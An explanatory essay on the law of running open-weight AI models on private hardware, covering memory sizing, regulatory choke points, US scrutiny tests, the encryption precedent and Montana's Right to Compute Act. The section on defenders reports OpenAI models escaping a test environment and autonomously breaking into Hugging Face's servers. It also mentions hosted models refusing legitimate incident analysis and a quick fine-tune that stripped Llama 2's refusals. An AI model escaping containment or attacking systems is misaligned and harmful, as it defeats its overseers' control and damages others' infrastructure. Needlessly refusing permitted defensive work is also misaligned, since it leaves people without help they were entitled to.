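# The legal status of running AI models on private hardware, and computing power as a national security concern

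## What running a model yourself involves, and what the law can act on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines instead of a company's servers. Few laws address the practice directly, and people disagree about what the law should be. Some argue that running a model at home should be as unrestricted as running a spreadsheet, and that it may be protected speech. Others argue that advanced chips and capable models are security assets, which the state may restrict as it restricts other sensitive technology. Most of the law in dispute is American.

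Suppose an accountant in Ohio has a gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card. She wants help reading her clients' files without sending them to anyone. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights, built for machines like hers. The download page, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, offers a compressed version as a single 16.8 GB file. She installs a free program, llama.cpp, and downloads the file from Hugging Face, the main public host for open models. The model still answers after she unplugs the network cable. Because it runs on her own computer, no company logs her questions, and she has no account that a company could suspend.

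A customer who uses a closed model through an app or website is in a much weaker position, because the developer can cut off access. The newspaper Dawn reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, and that the company took the models offline entirely because of the complexity of screening its users. Nobody could withdraw the accountant's copy this way, because developers who publish weights cannot rescind access to them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted this in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Even if a host deletes its copy, users can pass theirs on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to switch off.

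### Weights, and the program that reads them

The file on the accountant's disk consists almost entirely of numbers, the model's weights. When she types a question, llama.cpp converts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs the tokens through a long series of multiplications with the weights to compute a score for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Engineers call this inference, as distinct from training, the much more expensive process that sets the weights.

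Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's early LLaMA models on ordinary processors, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026). To generate each token, the machine has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Meta measured about 75 tokens a second on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, without any speed-up techniques. If the card reads the whole 16.8 GB file of weights for each token, it reads about 1.25 terabytes a second. So what a private machine can run depends mostly on whether its memory is large enough to hold the weights and fast enough to deliver them.

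### The memory sum

The size of the weights follows from a short formula, in which "parameters" is another word for weights:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually distribute weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 GB of memory. That is nearly twice the 32 GB on an RTX 5090.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so going from 16 bits to 4 means rounding heavily. At 4 bits, 30 billion parameters need 30 × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 GB, which fits on the accountant's 24 GB card. Meta, which developed Muse Glimmer, reports that in its own tests this rounding lowered the model's accuracy by 1% on average across 15 common benchmarks.

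Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The text part of Muse Glimmer has about 28 billion parameters, so a 16.8 GB file works out at 4.8 bits per parameter. This is partly because the common formats keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision, as *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) notes in describing a set of locally run models, and partly because they store scaling factors for blocks of weights. In *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs*, Khalil, Heilles and colleagues (2025) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on a 32 GB card, using a nominally 6-bit format that took 6.57 bits per weight, or about 25 GB in total.

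Inference uses the rest of the card's memory as working memory, mainly for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far and grows with the length of the conversation. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running models with very little memory, warns that a model may fit on a disk and still fail to run for lack of working memory. Meta estimates that Muse Glimmer needs about 17 GB with a working context, or 20 GB with the add-ons for reading images and speeding up generation.

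At the other end of the range is Mistral Large 4, which has about 1.05 trillion parameters and whose weights Mistral published on 29 October 2026. At 4 bits each, the parameters need 1,050 × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 GB. The official 4-bit version takes about 610 GB, according to *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. A typical gaming computer has 16 to 32 GB of main memory and less than that on its graphics card.

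| Model | Bits per parameter | Plain sum | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion) | 4 | 15 GB | 16.8 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 (1.05 trillion) | 8 | 1,050 GB | over 1 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4 | 525 GB | about 610 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2 | 263 GB | about 298 GB |

Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model at each step. news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, an Austrian report on the release, puts the active part at 52 billion parameters, or five of more than a hundred subnetworks. This cuts the arithmetic but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts and all of them have to stay available.

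Some models that are too big for a gaming card can still run outside a data centre. Spider's Web reports that the Hugging Face team ran Mistral Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. They must have used a version smaller than the 610 GB one. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models, lists a version that needs 256 to 270 GB in its guide *Mistral Large 4*, and claims that it keeps 91% of the original's accuracy on one measure. Owners can also split a model of this design between the graphics card and cheaper main memory, though the model then runs more slowly. A rule that assumed very large models never run on private hardware would already be out of date. Whether a model fits on a machine doesn't show how capable or dangerous it is.

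### Changing the weights

Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, such as a firm's own documents, to change its behaviour. This takes more memory than inference, because training must track how each weight should change. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts the practical minimum for fine-tuning all the weights at 16 bits at eight Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips with 80 GB each. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of numbers, needs one H100.

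Smaller models need less computing power. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of how local models affect regulation, describes an experiment in which researchers used 100 examples and an hour on a single consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly all the unsafe requests it had originally refused. Although Llama 2 is now an old model, the experiment still shows that the model on a user's disk may not behave like the one the developer tested. A rule that requires developers to build in refusals therefore governs what they publish but does little to determine what people run.

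### Six points where a law can act

A good deal happens between the chip factory and any harm that someone does with a model. A legislature can step in at six points:

1. **The chip.** The state can require a licence to sell or export powerful chips, or limit who may buy them. Such a rule binds manufacturers and sellers.
2. **Publishing the weights.** It can demand tests before release, or forbid the release of some models. This binds developers and the sites that host their files.
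3. **Downloading or possessing the weights.** It can make hosts check who their users are, or make it an offence to have a certain file.
4. **Running the model.** It can require a permit for local execution, or ban it for some models. On private hardware this binds the user alone.
5. **The output.** It can forbid particular material however people produce it. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, for instance, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, and covers computer-generated ones.
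6. **The use.** It can punish fraud or computer intrusion without asking which tool the offender used.

These differ greatly in how easily the state can see a violation. A shop sold the accountant her graphics card and Hugging Face served her the file, so in both cases a company could keep records or refuse. Once she has unplugged the cable, no company is involved. To enforce a ban on possessing or running the model, officials would need to search her computer, and they would first need a reason to suspect her. Output and use become visible when she sends something to another person or when there is a victim.

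Hugging Face hosts model files, and the founding team of llama.cpp joined the company in February 2026. Lee and colleagues argue that it now holds a dominant position across the distribution of models, the conversion of their files and the software that loads them. A government looking for a single company to pressure would probably start there. Determined users could still share models by BitTorrent or by copying a disk, so the pressure would work best on people who made little effort to avoid it.

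Size also matters because, as NTIA observed, large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. If a business rents machines to run Mistral Large 4, a rule about running models could bind the company that supplies the machines. The same rule would have far less effect on Muse Glimmer running in Ohio.

Choosing among the six involves a trade-off. A rule on chips or publication takes effect before any harm occurs, but it burdens everyone, including the nearly all who are harmless. Rules on output and use affect only people who do something wrong, but generally after the damage is done. That delay is tolerable for a forged invoice, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it is tolerable for the worst things a capable model might help someone do.

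### Two meanings of "controlled hardware"

The phrase "controlled hardware" can be confusing because it has two nearly unrelated meanings. Privacy advocates who recommend hardware "under your control" mean that the user decides what the machine runs and who can look at it. Trade lawyers call a chip "controlled" if sending it to certain countries or buyers requires a government licence.

Below, "private hardware" means hardware that the user owns or controls, and "export-controlled hardware" means chips that need a licence to cross some borders. The same chip can be both. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its rules on chip exports to China to cover the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card. Exporters could no longer ship the card to China freely, but an American who already owned one could go on using it as before, because the rule restricted exports and placed no limit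 on what owners ran on the card. The question of where the government should draw such lines, including how much computing power should make a chip subject to controls, belongs to the case for treating computing power as a security asset.

### What the law asks of ordinary software

Anyone who wants to treat local AI as ordinary software needs to know how the law treats ordinary software. In the United States, nobody needs the government's permission to write, install or run a program, and no official keeps a list of who has which programs. (The "licence" that comes with a program is permission from the copyright holder, not the government.) But several bodies of law still apply.

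Muse Glimmer is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets the accountant use, change and redistribute the model as long as she keeps the notices. Mistral Large 4 has tighter terms. According to news.at, users may train it further and use it commercially, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. Copyright may not cover a model's weights, because it protects human authorship and the weights are computed by a machine. A developer may therefore have to rely on contract instead.

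Computer-crime law covers what people do to other people's machines. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute, punishes unauthorised access and the deliberate spread of damaging code, even if the intruder had a model type the commands. Product rules mostly bind those who sell or supply software. A company that markets a program to diagnose disease may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, while a hobbyist who tries the same thing on her own scans does not. The European Union's AI Act is broadly similar. It puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models, eases some of them for freely licensed models unless a model poses "systemic risk", and exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. Export law covers software as well as chips, though the American rules do not apply to most published software.

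The law also bans some software outright. Since 1998, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has prohibited distributing programs whose main purpose is to break copy protection. Someone who thinks AI models should be treated like ordinary software could therefore consistently accept a narrow rule against a specific kind of model.

The accountant may run the model because no law forbids it. This default freedom is weaker than a guaranteed right, which would limit the laws a legislature could pass. Congress or the Ohio legislature could narrow her freedom with an ordinary statute, and the question would then be how strictly a court would review that statute.

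### How closely a court examines a rule

American courts apply constitutional tests of very different strictness, and the choice of test often decides the case.

Rational-basis review is the default for economic and technical regulation. Under this test, a law stands unless the challenger shows that it could not reasonably serve any legitimate purpose, and challengers rarely win. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, though it conceded that the requirement might often be needless and wasteful.

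Courts commonly apply intermediate scrutiny when a law burdens speech but aims at something else. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it may not burden much more speech than it needs to. David O'Brien burned his draft card in protest and lost his case in 1968 because the Supreme Court accepted that running the draft required people to keep their cards, whatever message the burning conveyed.

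Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass, and it usually applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town failed this test because it treated signs giving directions to a church service more harshly than political signs.

Prior restraint is a type of rule, not a fourth test. It forbids expression in advance or requires people to get permission first, instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts start from a heavy presumption against it. In 1971 the government could not stop the *New York Times* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, although it argued that publication would harm national security.

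Suppose Congress required a permit to run any model above a certain size. If a court treated this as regulation of a machine, it would apply rational-basis review, and a plausible fear of misuse would probably be enough to uphold the law. If the court held that running a model is expression, and that the rule targeted dangerous functions regardless of what the model wrote, the government would have to defend the rule with evidence, and the accountant could point to the many people like her whom it burdened for no benefit. If the permit depended on what the model was willing to write about, the court would likely apply strict scrutiny. In either of the last two cases, she could also challenge the permit requirement itself as a prior restraint.

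## The case for treating local AI as ordinary software

People who see local AI as ordinary software would not require a permit to run it. In their view, an accountant in Ohio who runs a model on her own computer has installed a program, the law already covers any harm she might do with it, and she should not have to explain to anyone why she has it.

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model about as capable as the best public models from the start of the year. Within days, news outlets reported that the Trump administration might bar Americans from using Chinese open models. Two groups of companies wrote to Washington in protest, and several commentators also argued against a ban.

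### Punishing conduct

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants regulators and prosecutors to "focus on conduct, not code". Fraud statutes apply equally to a man who defrauds pensioners with letters he wrote himself and one who has a model write them. A rule about the model would also bind everyone else who has the file, so the state should regulate outputs and uses and leave people free to download and run models.

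Supporters of treating local AI as ordinary software can point to the dispute over Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training it on Fable's answers. He said that Moonshot had evaded detection while collecting the answers and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) points out that these are complaints about deceptive accounts and smuggled chips, which the government can pursue without any rule on who may run the resulting weights. Stout wants AI companies to police their own APIs, the connections through which customers' software sends requests to a hosted model. The companies can see sign-ups, payments and query patterns long before a regulator could. Anthropic, for instance, traced more than 16 million exchanges with its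 Claude models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese laboratories.

This remedy depends on a company between the user and the model, and there is none when the model runs locally. If someone uses a model at home to plan a crime, dealing with them is left to the ordinary police. Supporters of this view accept that enforcement comes later, as the law does for most crime. Their argument is much weaker when the harm would be too large for later punishment to be adequate, or when the offender lives beyond the reach of American courts.

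The law sometimes punishes people before any harm occurs. Many states make it a crime to carry burglary tools with intent to break in. A similar offence for AI would still fit the principle, because the prosecutor would have to prove what the owner meant to do.

The principle also leaves open whether to restrict chip exports. Someone can oppose regulating the private use of models and still support requiring a licence to ship the hardware to China. Schnapper-Casteras counts denying advanced chips to prohibited buyers among the better-targeted tools, while Stout would abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

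### The same rule for like technologies

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should treat different technologies even-handedly and keep doing so as they change. Whether an accountant prepares returns with a tax program or a language model, the same rules on accuracy and confidentiality should apply.

Schnapper-Casteras uses the principle to argue against a ban on Chinese models. He asks how the ban would apply to an American firm running one on its own servers, or to a version that an American startup had improved. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a column on a congressional report, that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, has already built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that a US government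 website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Because anyone can retrain the weights, it is hard to say how much a Chinese model must change before it no longer counts as one.

The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares open models with closed ones. It argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

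The principle of neutrality doesn't establish which technologies are alike. Suppose Congress required every developer of a powerful model to be able to withdraw it within a day. The wording would treat Anthropic and Meta identically, but Meta could not comply for any model whose weights it had published. Supporters of open weights would call this a disguised ban. Their opponents would answer that being able to recall a product is a real difference, and that the law may take account of it. Neutrality therefore seems a good argument against legal distinctions based on a model's nationality, but a weaker one against distinctions based on what a model can do or whether anyone can withdraw it.

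### Privacy and the off switch

The accountant runs her model locally to keep her clients' files confidential, and businesses have the same concern on a larger scale. *Why We Signed an Industry-Wide Letter on Open Weights* (2026), by the venture capital firm Emergence Capital, lists keeping sensitive data in-house among the firm's reasons for supporting open models.

Running a model locally protects data only as well as the owner protects the machine, and the software around the model can still send data out. But the weights themselves transmit nothing, so a Chinese model running offline in Ohio does not send data to the Chinese government. The congressional report that Uren describes raises a different concern, that Chinese models may have flaws that ordinary security evaluations miss. Uren finds this "a bit handwavy", since it could be true of any AI system. He notes that the delivery company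 DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, treats their outputs as untrusted and checks the files for tampering.

The other attraction is that nobody else can turn the model off. When Anthropic took its most powerful models offline after the government's order in June 2026, its customers could only wait. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter within three days asking for a reversal, The Next Web reported. Local models also keep working during ordinary outages. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't tolerate a lost connection or even the short delay of sending data to a distant server and back.

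A downloaded copy of a model is safe from withdrawal, but its user still depends on new releases because old models lose their value quickly. A government could stop the next version from being published even if it could not reach copies already on private computers. Some supporters therefore also want a legal guarantee, such as the right to compute that Montana has enacted.

### Models that defenders can run

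In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had done it after escaping a test environment. The break-in left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help analyze it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials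 the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the team would normally have expected, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His company's business depends on open models, and it is the only source for how much GLM-5.2 helped. Its written account is more restrained. The security team advises other defenders to have a capable local model ready before an incident, but adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

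An AI company could fix the refusals by vetting incident responders in advance and relaxing its filters for them. But Hugging Face would still have had to send the credentials to an outside firm in the middle of a break-in. So there would still be a case for local models, though a narrower one, even if hosted models refused less often.

Stout also argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that local models may be the only affordable way to check messages for phishing or review logs on that scale. This is plausible for routine work that a small model can do. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own servers, so its experience is weak evidence of how a dentist's office would cope with a similar attack.

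Researchers also argue that having a model's weights lets outsiders repeat a test on exactly the same model, measure what happens inside it and retrain it to see which safeguards survive. The public learned of a weakness in Llama 2 because researchers used this access to remove its refusals. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would make Chinese models opaque to American evaluators while leaving them available to everyone else.

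Brookings goes further and describes open systems as easier to evaluate because anyone can scrutinise them. The comparison with open-source software is a bit generous. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read 30 billion weights that way. Outsiders have to test the model's behaviour and hope they tried the right inputs. Having the weights allows better tests but does not guarantee that anyone will find a hidden flaw.

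### Competition, and who signed the letters

The remaining argument is that if the government restricts open weights, the few companies that sell access to closed models will gain market power, because customers will have to buy from them. Stout says a ban would give these companies "a legally protected moat".

This was the main theme of the letters that the newly formed Little Tech Association sent on 22 July to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios. By Schnapper-Casteras's count, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed. They asked the administration not to cut off American developers from Chinese open-weight models, and to use targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* reports that they also wanted "world-class American-made open-weight models". They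 cited a survey of founders in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products.

Their interest is financial, because AI is one of their larger costs. The congressional report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, predicted in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* (2026) that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban. A founder with a cheap supplier has a reason to say this, although it might be true.

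Larger companies followed on 24 July with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to policymakers in general. It launched with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face (Rigsby, *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*). It had 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026) and later about 270.

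These companies asked for more than the startups did. They wanted the government to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked policymakers not to treat distillation in general as theft. In the letter, which does not mention China, they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a released model or easily trace altered versions.

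Most of the signatories sell something that customers need more of when models are cheap. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models would increase Nvidia's chip sales. *AI is Oil, Not God*, from the business newsletter Not Boring, lists others: Dell sells machines to run the models, Hugging Face hosts the files, and venture capital firms own stakes in companies that build on the models. Schnapper-Casteras is himself a partner in a venture firm that invests in AI.

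Google and OpenAI fit this account less well, because they depend mainly on closed models. Both signed a few days late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Signing may have had little downside for them, because Politico's sources had already said that senior officials were not seriously considering an outright ban.

Anthropic also has a financial interest, on the other side. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had pushed for curbs on Chinese models, and the startups named it as the company that would profit. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never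 been his goal. Since both sides have money at stake, it seems better to judge the arguments than the people making them.

The competition argument is strong against a ban on publishing or hosting open weights. In August 2026, 60 percent of the American token requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Losing so many cheap suppliers would very likely raise prices. But OpenRouter's customers use models on other people's servers. A law that let companies host open models but stopped the accountant from running one at home would keep most of the downward pressure on prices, so the argument supports the startups' case more than hers. Open models also don't prevent concentration elsewhere, since Hugging Face dominates their distribution.

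Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, argues instead that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models because rivals give away something almost as good. Stout answers that customers will pay for the best model if they still want it, and if they don't, the free version is good enough. He cites Linux, a free operating system on which companies built Android and much of the cloud. His answer addresses the fear that nobody would invest at all, but it doesn't show that investment would stay as high.

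By November 2026 the administration had not restricted Chinese models. Officials were discussing a milder rule that would require American companies that use these models to say so on their websites.

### The encryption precedent

Supporters of this view point out that Washington has faced a similar question before, with encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many, which makes guessing infeasible.

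In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country, but exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were about 40 bits long. Officials wanted the National Security Agency to keep reading foreign communications, and the FBI worried about criminals using encryption.

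The rule worked badly for software. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators looked into him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a printed book, because the export rules treated books more leniently than disks. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

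In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held a copy of the keys. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted one. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and let people post open-source encryption code online once they had notified the government.

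By then, computers had become fast enough to break the permitted keys. In 1995 a French researcher cracked a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on his laboratory's machines. Online shopping needed stronger protection than such keys offered. Foreign companies were selling encryption that American companies could not, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The courts had added pressure by ruling that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's encryption code was speech. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but my guess is that lost sales influenced the administration more than the First Amendment did.

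The old rules were still causing security problems in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into falling back on the weak keys that the rules had once required American exporters to support.

Much of this carries over to AI. Weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, capable ones come from abroad, and a restriction would mainly affect law-abiding people. But the precedent concerns export and publication, since the US government never stopped Americans from running strong encryption at home. The FBI's director asked Congress for domestic controls in 1997, and Congress did not enact them. Opponents of a ban on local execution can say that the government did not restrict private use even at the height of the encryption dispute, but they can't claim that a ban was tried and failed.

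### How far the analogy goes

The more serious difficulty is that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. If the accountant encrypts her disk, the only people worse off are those who want to read it, who may include police with a warrant. Criminals can also use encryption aggressively, as when ransomware encrypts other people's files, but they have to break in first, and encryption doesn't help them do that.

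A capable model might harm people who never chose to run it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and found a way in by trying alternatives faster than a person could. These were closed models, so the incident is not evidence about open ones in particular, but it does show that software of this general kind can do such harm. Officials in the 1990s feared losing the ability to monitor criminals and foreign governments, and officials today also have to consider software that could carry out part of an attack.

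The usual reply is that plenty of ordinary software can be used to harm other people. A general-purpose computer can run any program, including a malicious one. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into a program a machine can run, can produce viruses as well as video games. Metasploit, a free toolkit for security testers, includes ready-made attacks on known flaws. Americans may own all of these, and the law punishes people who use them to break into others' computers.

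Germany took a stricter approach in 2007, when it made supplying programs designed for hacking a crime. This alarmed security professionals who needed such programs for their jobs. In 2009 its Constitutional Court interpreted the law narrowly, so that it did not cover tools with legitimate uses merely because criminals could also use them. People who want local AI treated as ordinary software would draw a similar line for AI.

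The reply works better for some of these tools than for others. A compiler doesn't show its users what to attack or how, so they have to supply all the skill themselves. Metasploit is closer to an AI model, because it lets people use attacks they could not have written. But it mostly covers flaws that are already public and that defenders can fix, and a person normally chooses each step. OpenAI's models, by contrast, got onto the internet through a flaw in a commercial product whose maker did not know about the flaw, and they carried on from there without anyone directing them.

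Local AI differs from other software in degree, by how much skill it supplies, and the degree matters a lot. Muse Glimmer summarising tax files in Ohio is a lot like a spreadsheet. Few people would say the same of a program that could reliably talk a novice through making a dangerous virus, even if it came as an ordinary download. Calling local models ordinary software means believing either that their marginal risk is small, meaning they add little to the harm people could already do, or that they help defenders at least as much as attackers. The second claim is easier to believe for computer security than for biology. A company that finds a hole in its software can often patch it within days, but there is no equivalent for the human immune system.

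## The case for a legal right to compute

The accountant in Ohio is free to run her model today because no law forbids it, and treating the model as ordinary software wouldn't change that. Supporters of a right to compute want a stronger guarantee. They would make the government justify every limit on owning or using a computer, and have courts strike down the limits it can't justify.

A city worried about house fires might require a permit for any home computer with more than one graphics card. Under rational-basis review, the city would almost certainly win a court challenge, because the worry is plausible and the city doesn't have to prove it. A right to compute would require the city to show that these computers start fires and that enforcing its existing electrical code would not be enough. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills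 for state legislators, says this "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government".

Cars and medicines get no such protection, so supporters need a reason to single out computers. Keith Ammon, a Republican who sponsored a right-to-compute bill in New Hampshire, gave one in an email quoted in Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. He compared logic gates, the elementary switches in every computer, to the letters of the alphabet. The government needs a very good reason to restrict how people combine letters, and he thinks the same should hold for gates. People do use computers to read, write and calculate, and a rule about the machine can affect all of these activities at once. But the comparison is incomplete, because a program, unlike a pamphlet, can shut down a hospital's network without persuading anyone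 to act.

A more practical argument is that a legislature can pass a rule quickly after a frightening news story, while the people it burdens are scattered and may never learn what they would have done without it. Requiring the state to show evidence of a danger before restricting computing guards against hasty rules, but the state may then have to wait for proof of a danger that it would have been better to prevent.

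### What Montana enacted

Montana was the first state to enact a legal right to compute, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Governor Greg Gianforte signed Senate Bill 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), on 16 April 2025.

In the act's opening findings, the legislature states that two rights already in Montana's constitution, the right to acquire and possess property and the freedom of expression, "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. This lends the act some constitutional weight, but it doesn't bind judges, who decide for themselves what the constitution means. The finding is also less helpful to data centres than it looks, because the section it cites for property rights also guarantees "a clean and healthful environment", which a county can cite when it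 restricts a data centre.

The definition of "computational resources" covers any tool, system or infrastructure, digital or analog, that helps to compute, store or handle information, explicitly including hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. In Montana, the accountant's graphics card, llama.cpp and the file of weights would all qualify. A phone, arguably a filing cabinet, and a data centre would too.

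The act binds the state, its counties and cities, and all their departments. It applies to their laws, permits and administrative practices when these restrict the "common or intended use" of a resource by its owner or by people the owner invites to use it. It does not bind private companies, so an employer can still ban local models from office laptops, and Hugging Face can still refuse to host a file.

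Under the act, a restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the strict scrutiny test, nearly word for word. The act also defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve through less restrictive means, so officials would have to explain why a milder rule would fail.

The clause containing this test has a potentially important ambiguity. It concerns government actions that restrict private ownership or use for lawful purposes, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A challenger would read the quoted words as a description of every such restriction, so all of them would have to pass the test. A government lawyer would read them as a further condition, so a student fighting a school's ban on phones in class would first have to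 prove that the ban infringed both rights. The codified version, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), keeps the ambiguity. The findings support the challenger's reading because they apply the same test to "any restrictions" without the extra words. But a judge reluctant to apply strict scrutiny to phones in classrooms might well prefer the narrower reading.

Four interests automatically count as compelling:

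- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk-management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centres, such as unreasonable noise.

A rule that serves one of these interests must still be necessary and narrowly tailored. The list is open-ended, so a court could add interests the legislature did not include, such as preventing biological attacks or computer intrusion. The act's preamble does mention industry leaders' concern about a "high risk to public health and safety" from some uses of powerful computing.

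The act imposes one duty of its own. When an AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, such as a power station, whoever deploys it must develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised standard. The duty covers only systems that make "a consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one, and the act doesn't define that phrase. The deployer may write the policy after switching the system on, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act sets no penalty for not having a policy. The final text doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or an annual review, although the Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, says the law requires both. Legislators dropped a shutdown requirement before passing the bill.

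### A county limit on data centres

A hypothetical Montana county adopts two rules. One bars data centres from exceeding 50 decibels at a neighbour's boundary at night. The other bans data centres larger than 10,000 square feet anywhere in the county.

A court would probably uphold the noise rule, because preventing nuisances is on the list of compelling interests, the rule targets the nuisance itself, and an operator can comply by installing quieter fans. It would probably strike down the size limit, which bans a large, quiet building and allows a small, noisy one. If the county defended the limit by citing concern about electricity bills, it would have to persuade the court that high bills were a compelling interest even though they are not a common-law nuisance, and that charging data centres a higher rate would not solve the problem.

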